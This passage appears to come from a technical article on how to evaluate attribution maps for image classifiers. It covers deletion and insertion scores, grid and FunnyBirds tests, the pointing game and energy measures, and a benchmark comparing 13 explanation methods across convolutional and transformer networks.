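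The score is the insertion score with a blurred baseline minus the deletion score with a zero baseline. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the method averaged 0.494 across four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for the plain gradient. It was best on three of the four classifiers but fifth on VGG-16, where it trailed RISE by 0.139. Once trained, the method produced each map in 4 milliseconds, while RISE took almost 13 seconds.

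A method trained to maximise a score will usually do well on it, so the score is no longer an independent test. Møller and colleagues reply that the training varies the baseline and the number of pixels, and that their method also passes a randomisation test and resists small amounts of noise. They repeated the evaluation with three baselines on one classifier.

| Baseline | Trained ranking network | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
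|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blurred copy | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The order of the three methods is the same with all three fillings, but the ranking network was trained with those fillings. One not used in training would be a harder test.

None of their measures tests whether the classifier reaches its answer through the original features, and Zhang and McMillan's result shows that a record score is not enough to establish that the maps are sound. The maps may still be sound, since a single network that ranks pixels for every photograph has less freedom than a separate search for each one.

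### Scores that test different statements

Deletion and insertion would sometimes disagree even with an ideal baseline. In the earlier husky photograph, either patch of snow adds 4 to the wolf score, and having both adds no more. If the trees now add 2 and the face still subtracts 1, the whole photograph scores 5. One map marks the left snow as most important, and another marks the trees.

| Region marked | Score with only this region visible | Fall in score when it is hidden |
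|---|---|---|
| Left snow | 4 | 0 |
| Trees | 2 | 2 |

The first step of insertion tests which region is enough to produce a high wolf score, which here is the snow. The first step of deletion tests which region is needed for that score. The trees rank first on this test because when one patch of snow is hidden, the other makes up for it.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that much of the disagreement between scores is of this sort. They rewrote eight published scores in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. Some scores test whether the attributions predict the size of each change. Others test whether the marked features are necessary or sufficient for the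 model's prediction.

On this view, someone has to decide what an explanation should show about the model before testing its accuracy. The choice depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to know whether a feeder alone triggers "hummingbird" should test whether the marked region is enough to produce that label. If the engineer wants to know whether the classifier would still work without the feeders, the test should be whether it needs them.

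The argument is persuasive for deletion and insertion, but it doesn't justify every disagreement. In the horse example, both baselines test whether the classifier needs the tag, and the black one tests it badly. Shanklin and colleagues don't settle whether the choice of baseline is part of the question or part of the measurement. Their form also excludes tests that change the model, such as ROAR. Their worked example is about letters explaining why credit was refused, and nobody has yet shown how well the approach settles choices for image classifiers.

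### Photographs in a grid

The difficulty in all these tests is that nobody knows the correct map. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele built a test in which part of the correct map is known. They placed four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid and passed each one through the convolutional layers separately, so each had its own class scores that the other three could not affect.

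A faithful map for the top-left photograph must leave the other three cells blank. The researchers measured the share of the positive attribution that fell in the right cell:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{positive attribution in the right cell}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and one that spreads attribution evenly scores ¼. The bottom-right photograph showed the same class as the top-left one, to detect methods that mark any object of the class whether or not the network used it.

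Grad-CAM marked both because it averages derivatives across positions. Suppose each cell has one position, and a feature map for dogs has the values 4, 0, 0 and 4. Only the top-left cell can affect the score, so the derivatives are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average, ¼, becomes the weight for the whole feature map, and the result is 1, 0, 0 and 1. Half of the attribution is therefore in a cell that had no influence on the score. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average, avoided this error.

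The gradient methods were nearly perfect, and occlusion also did well. RISE did poorly because a pixel gets credit whenever it shares a random mask with an important one, and 1,000 masks didn't average this out.

The near-perfect result is less impressive than it sounds, because a cell with no connection to a class score has zero gradient by construction. Guided Backpropagation also passed, although its maps barely depend on the upper layers. The test also can't measure whether a map marks the right pixels inside the right cell, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge.

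They also ran the more common version of the test, in which the network processes the whole grid at once. The gradient methods did poorly and Grad-CAM did well. But Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while gradient methods explain all of it, which is harder. When the researchers applied Integrated Gradients and input times gradient at that same layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of the difference between the methods therefore came from the layer at which each was applied.

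Blurring the Integrated Gradients maps also closed the gap. On VGG-11, Integrated Gradients at the pixels beat Grad-CAM at the last layer when the blur was wide enough. Blurring also improved input times gradient on VGG-11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, a common step that recentres the activations. An engineer therefore can't assume that a fix for one architecture will work on another.

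### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids both the baseline and the grid. Its images show computer-drawn birds assembled from parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. To remove the beak, the software redraws the scene without it, so there is no painted patch. The training images include birds with missing parts, so they are familiar to the network. Researchers can rank the parts by how much the class score falls when each one is removed, then compare this ranking with the one in an attribution map.

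Removing one part at a time has the same weakness as occlusion. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the species, both will seem unimportant. The FunnyBirds images are also much simpler than photographs, and an engineer has to train a network on them first. A method may pass on FunnyBirds and still fail on X-rays, though failing on FunnyBirds is a reason to doubt it.

### Testing on one's own data

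Gevaert and colleagues recommend computing the scores on the engineer's own data and network. They compared 14 methods on eight image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Scores meant to measure the same quality often ranked the methods differently. Results on one collection didn't reliably carry over to another, even for the randomisation test. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several baselines and so takes more computation, did not always beat DeepLIFT.

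They also tested whether each method did significantly better than random attributions. Without the random row in the breast MRI results, the black-patch scores would make the methods look good and nearly equal.

Scoring takes little compute. With 20 steps, 14 methods and 256 photographs, one score takes about 72,000 forward passes, though making the maps may take longer. But even on the engineer's own photographs, the benchmark's results depend on the baseline and on what the score tests. If the fault might involve dark tags, for instance, a black baseline would be a poor choice on any data.

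Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that they often resolve conflicts between explanations by ad hoc rules, such as trusting a favourite method. An engineer who keeps the more convincing map of the horse photograph would probably choose the one that marks the horse and discard the one that marks the tag.

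## Thirteen methods on eight architectures

Scores for explanation methods often don't carry over between image collections, and they may not carry over between architectures either. Nishankar and colleagues tested this in an August 2026 preprint by applying 13 methods to eight networks.

One network is ResNet-50, which is convolutional. The other seven use attention, the basic operation of transformers. Every network processed photographs from the same set of 1,000 from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with exact outlines of the objects. The researchers used a single random seed. They acknowledge that the study can't fully separate the effects of architecture and size, because the networks have between 9 and 88 million weights.

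### Running times

The table gives the average time per map and the time that 50,000 maps would take, one for each photograph in ImageNet's validation set. Nobody would read that many maps, but software that groups maps, such as SpRAy, needs one for every photograph.

| Method | One photograph | 50,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 ms | 17 minutes |
| Input times gradient | 22.1 ms | 18 minutes |
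| Grad-CAM++ | 24.0 ms | 20 minutes |
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 ms | 22 minutes |
| Plain gradient | 31.9 ms | 27 minutes |
| GradientSHAP (SHAP with gradients) | 32.7 ms | 27 minutes |
| VarGrad | 40.4 ms | 34 minutes |
| Attention rollout | 41.0 ms | 34 minutes |
| AttnLRP | 57.4 ms | 48 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients | 480 ms | 6.7 hours |
| RISE | 670 ms | 9.3 hours |
| LIME | 1.5 s | 21 hours |
| Occlusion | 11 s | 6.4 days |

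Batching may partly explain why SmoothGrad wasn't slower than the plain gradient. The study doesn't state how many noisy copies it used, but a graphics processor can handle a small batch in nearly the same time as one copy. Batching wouldn't make SmoothGrad faster than the plain gradient, though. Input times gradient also took 10 milliseconds less than the plain gradient, even though it adds a multiplication, so the software probably explains why both methods were faster.

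*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022), an earlier benchmark of nine methods on 12 convolutional networks, has a similar oddity. It measured 108 milliseconds for CAM and 34 for Grad-CAM, although CAM needs no backward pass. It also shows how much time batching can save, since Integrated Gradients with 50 steps took 196 milliseconds, only about 7.5 times as long as a single gradient.

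Batching may also explain much of the difference in running time between occlusion and RISE. If RISE used only 1,000 masks, its 670 milliseconds would be 0.67 milliseconds per pass. At that rate, occlusion would take about half a second to test the 729 positions of a 16-pixel patch that moves 8 pixels at a time. It took 11 seconds, which suggests that the software tested the positions one by one. If so, batching might cut the six days to about seven hours. This is only an estimate, because the study doesn't give the number of masks or the patch size.

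A running time for RISE means little without the number of masks. Nourelahi and colleagues used 8,000 masks and measured 8.5 seconds. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) counts forward passes instead, which makes the figure independent of the hardware but ignores the savings from batching. Zhang and McMillan used the largest batches that fitted in memory and ran one warm-up photograph before timing. They note that this gives an average rate for many maps, not the delay for a single one.

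Engineers can also move most of the computation into training. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network on deletion and insertion scores, as Møller and colleagues did. The trained network produces a map in one pass, with a value for every pixel, whereas masking methods for transformers usually hide whole patches, so their maps look blocky.

The training can take a long time, though. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) cites 19 hours for ViT-Shapley, which learns to estimate Shapley values, on a dataset with only ten classes. In that time, occlusion could explain about 6,200 photographs at 11 seconds per map. The engineer would also have to retrain the explainer after each repair, because a repaired classifier is a new network.

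### How transformers pass information

A convolutional layer combines each position with its neighbours, so information from distant parts of the photograph meets only after many layers. The standard vision transformer in the benchmark, ViT-B/16, turns each of the photograph's 196 patches into a list of numbers, called a token. It adds a class token, which belongs to no patch. In every layer, each token collects information from all the others by attention:

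$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The layer calculates three lists of length $d$ from each token: $q$, $k$ and $v$. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ sets how much token $i$ takes from token $j$. Unlike filter weights, attention weights differ for every photograph. The class scores depend only on the final class token, so no last feature map feeds straight into them.

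The other six networks change this design, and none has a class token. Swin restricts attention to small windows, and PVT-v2 shrinks the grid that tokens attend to. MaxViT combines attention within local blocks with attention across a sparse grid that spans the image. MobileViT mixes attention with convolution. EfficientViT, which the benchmark includes in two sizes, uses linear attention, which omits the exponentials and takes less computation.

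### Attention rollout and AttnLRP

Attention rollout traces how much of each patch reaches the class token. It multiplies the tables of attention weights, layer by layer:

$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

$A_L$ is the table for layer $L$, averaged over the layer's sets of attention weights. The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection around the layer. The class token's row of the final $R$ is the attribution map.

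Suppose a photograph has two patches, one of a bird and one of sky. In every layer, the class token gives 80% of its attention to the bird and 20% to the sky, and each patch divides its attention equally between the two. After one layer, the class token's row has 0.4 for the bird and 0.1 for the sky. After two layers, the values are 0.525 and 0.225. After 12 layers, they are 0.501 and 0.499, so the map barely distinguishes the bird from the sky.

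Real attention weights vary between layers, but the benchmark's rollout maps were also nearly flat. They had the best stability score on ViT-B/16, but that is weak evidence of quality because a blank map would never change. The formula contains no class score, so "bird" and "dog" get the same map. Rollout ran only on ViT-B/16 because it needs a class token.

AttnLRP adapts relevance propagation to attention. The usual rules divide relevance according to an activation multiplied by a fixed weight, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the photograph, $a_{ij}$ and $v_j$. AttnLRP gives each half of the relevance. If an attention weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5 and the product has a relevance of 4, each gets 2. It then passes the attention weight's share back to $q$ and $k$ by treating the exponential formula as a straight line near its current value.

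The AttnLRP software has rules for standard attention but not for the variants in the other six networks, so it too ran only on ViT-B/16. Captum's version of relevance propagation ran on none of the networks because each family contained a different type of layer that it doesn't support. Su and Luo tested another relevance method for transformers. It needed a lot of memory to store scores for every layer, and it took 8.4 times as long as their own method, which uses one forward and one backward pass.

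### The pointing game and its limits

The benchmark's main measure of quality is the pointing game, which counts a hit when the map's highest point falls inside a rectangle around the labelled object. The rectangles cover 59% of the photograph on average, so a random point should score about 0.59. In the researchers' test it scored 0.61. Any compact map that favours the centre of the photograph does much better. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on three networks, and on ResNet-50 eight of the 11 methods scored at least 0.92. Nourelahi and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out photographs whose rectangle covered more than half of the image.

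How ties are handled can raise the score further. *Playing the network backward* (2026) counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest value lies on the object. Under that rule, a blank map always scores a hit, because all its pixels tie.

Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured energy, the share of the map's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. The outlines cover 18% of the photograph on average, so an even map scores 0.18. A map that gives 2 to every pixel of an object of that size and 1 to every other pixel always gets a perfect score in the pointing game, but its energy is only 0.31. No method's energy exceeded 0.60 on any network. On the three networks where Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing game score, its energy was 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60. The researchers consider energy the better measure, but they calculated it for only six methods, all gradient methods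 or class activation maps.

### Where Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ fail

On the two EfficientViT networks, Grad-CAM's pointing score fell to 0.70 and 0.55, and its energy to 0.39 and 0.27. These networks still end in a 7 by 7 grid of values, so Grad-CAM could still run. Nishankar and colleagues think linear attention mixes information from the whole image into every grid position, so a position no longer represents the matching part of the image. On 20 photographs, EfficientViT's final features varied about half as much across the grid as Swin's.

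Mixing can't be the whole explanation, because the tokens of ViT-B/16 also collect information from the whole image, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on that network. The researchers used one standard layer per network and didn't search for a better one. An engineer with a linear-attention network could try Grad-CAM on the grid from an earlier layer before ruling the method out.

Grad-CAM++ fails for a different reason. Where Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over a feature map, Grad-CAM++ gives each position its own weight:

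$$\alpha = \frac{D}{2D + T}$$

$D$ is the second derivative of the class score with respect to the value at that position. $T$ is the third derivative multiplied by the sum of the feature map. If $D$ is 1 and $T$ is −1.9, the weight is 10, but if a slight change to the photograph moves $T$ to −2.1, the weight becomes −10. Nishankar and colleagues argue that such cancellations are common when attention connects all positions and rare when attention is limited to small windows.

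Their stability tests fit this argument. They changed 100 photographs slightly and measured how much the maps changed, with lower scores for more stable maps. On Swin, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both had a median score of 0.18. On ViT-B/16, the median was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, whose worst map scored 523. On MaxViT, 78 of the 100 Grad-CAM++ maps had the same value everywhere. Grad-CAM++ still scored 0.80 on that network in the pointing game, perhaps because blank maps counted as hits.

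The choice of software also affected the results. Grad-CAM's average instability on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 with a public library and 0.27 with the researchers' own short program.

### Do rankings transfer?

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing score on each network and compared the rankings in pairs. The average correlation was 0.35, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was only 0.17. They conclude that a method's success on a convolutional network does little to predict how well it will do on a transformer.

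The pointing game exaggerates how much the ranking of methods changes between networks. When eight methods score between 0.92 and 0.98, their order is partly chance, so it varies from network to network. If we rank the six methods by their published energy scores instead, ResNet-50's ranking has a correlation of 0.82 to 0.97 with the ranking on every other network except the two EfficientViTs. For those two, which use linear attention, the correlation is about −0.1. Six methods are too few for precise figures, but the ranking seems to change mainly with linear attention, not between convolutional networks and transformers in general.

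### A faithfulness score that measured chance

The benchmark also included faithfulness correlation, a score meant to measure faithfulness. The software alters a random set of 224 pixels, records the change in the class score, and repeats this 20 times. It then correlates the changes with the total attribution of the altered pixels. The averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

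Even if attribution and class score were unrelated, correlations based on 20 repetitions would vary with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or about 0.23. The published scores had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25 across photographs, so nearly all the variation could be chance. Each set of 224 pixels is less than half a per cent of the photograph, and hiding so little may hardly affect the network. The researchers had reduced the repetitions from the software's default of 100 to save time, and they limit their conclusion to these settings.

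The averages are also further from zero than chance would explain with 1,000 photographs, since nearly all of them should then fall within 0.02 of zero. About 50 photographs would produce the published range. The pointing scores also fit a sample of 50, because for five of the networks, 53 of the 55 scores are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if the software had counted hits among 50 photographs. Nishankar and colleagues say that every score uses all 1,000, so there may be another explanation. If the number was 50, a pointing score of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.08.

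### Does more computation buy a better map?

Nishankar and colleagues conclude from a chart of running time against average pointing score that slower methods are no more faithful. The table shows averages over the eight networks for seven of the methods. The faithfulness estimate, a second attempt to measure faithfulness, hides 448 pixels at a time and checks whether the change in the output agrees with the attributions.

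| Method | Pointing game, average | Pointing game, worst network | Energy | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.62 | not measured | 0.05 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.68 | not measured | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.87 | 0.80 | not measured | −0.07 |
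| Occlusion | 0.84 | 0.66 | not measured | 0.08 |

On average, the slow methods did no better in the pointing game than Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. But LIME was the only method that never fell below 0.80, and RISE ranked best for stability, so the extra computation may make results more consistent across architectures. The faithfulness estimate ranks the methods differently, with RISE and occlusion ahead of Grad-CAM, but the differences weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. RISE might also have done better with more masks.

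Nourelahi and colleagues support the claim better, at least for convolutional networks. They tuned the masking methods for each network, and Grad-CAM and RISE were both among the best three on deletion, insertion, the pointing game and a stricter measure of overlap. Grad-CAM took about 1/250 as long as RISE. However, the deletion and insertion scores depended heavily on how confident each network was. A network that starts at a probability of 0.4 will usually get a lower deletion score than one that starts at 0.9, even with an equally good map, so these scores are a poor way to compare maps across networks.

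The larger problem is that the pointing game tests plausibility, not faithfulness, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) says that higher energy reflects higher fidelity, but this is true only if the network relies on the object. For the model that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a correct map would mark the tag and fail the pointing game, while a map that wrongly marked the horse would pass.

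ImageNet classifiers often use the background. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that networks trained only on backgrounds recognised around 40% to 50% of test images from nine groups of ImageNet classes, compared with 11% for guessing. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) used the ImageNet-S outlines to put objects on other backgrounds, and recognition declined steadily as the background became less related to the object. *Lost in Context* (2024) shows an explanation map that highlights a sofa even though the lakeside setting influenced the prediction. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) studies the same issue in vision software for self-driving cars.

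Measures of location and faithfulness can also rank methods differently. In Nourelahi and colleagues' results, the pointing game, a location measure, had a correlation of only 0.18 with insertion and −0.10 with deletion, which both measure faithfulness. When Su and Luo compared attention rollout with a relevance method on ImageNet, rollout overlapped more with the objects (36% versus 20%), but the relevance method had a higher symmetric score when they removed patches in order of importance (0.34 versus 0.27).

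In Akter and colleagues' study of brain scans, with ordinary training, maps for pituitary tumours peaked on the tumour in only 7% of cases, the lowest figure reported for any tumour type, yet they had the best deletion score. Their insertion score was the worst, so the network may simply stop predicting this tumour once much of the scan is missing.

The location a map marks can be used to test its faithfulness if the background carries no information about the class. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a dataset like this, with six kinds of geometric shape on busy scenes from *Where's Waldo?*. All six classes use the same range of backgrounds, and the networks still reach about 99% accuracy on test backgrounds they haven't seen. A map that marks the background is therefore wrong. But a network might recognise a triangle by one corner, so a map that leaves out the rest could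 still be right. Some of the shapes are very small, which puts coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's at a disadvantage. The pointing game hides this disadvantage because its rectangles are large.
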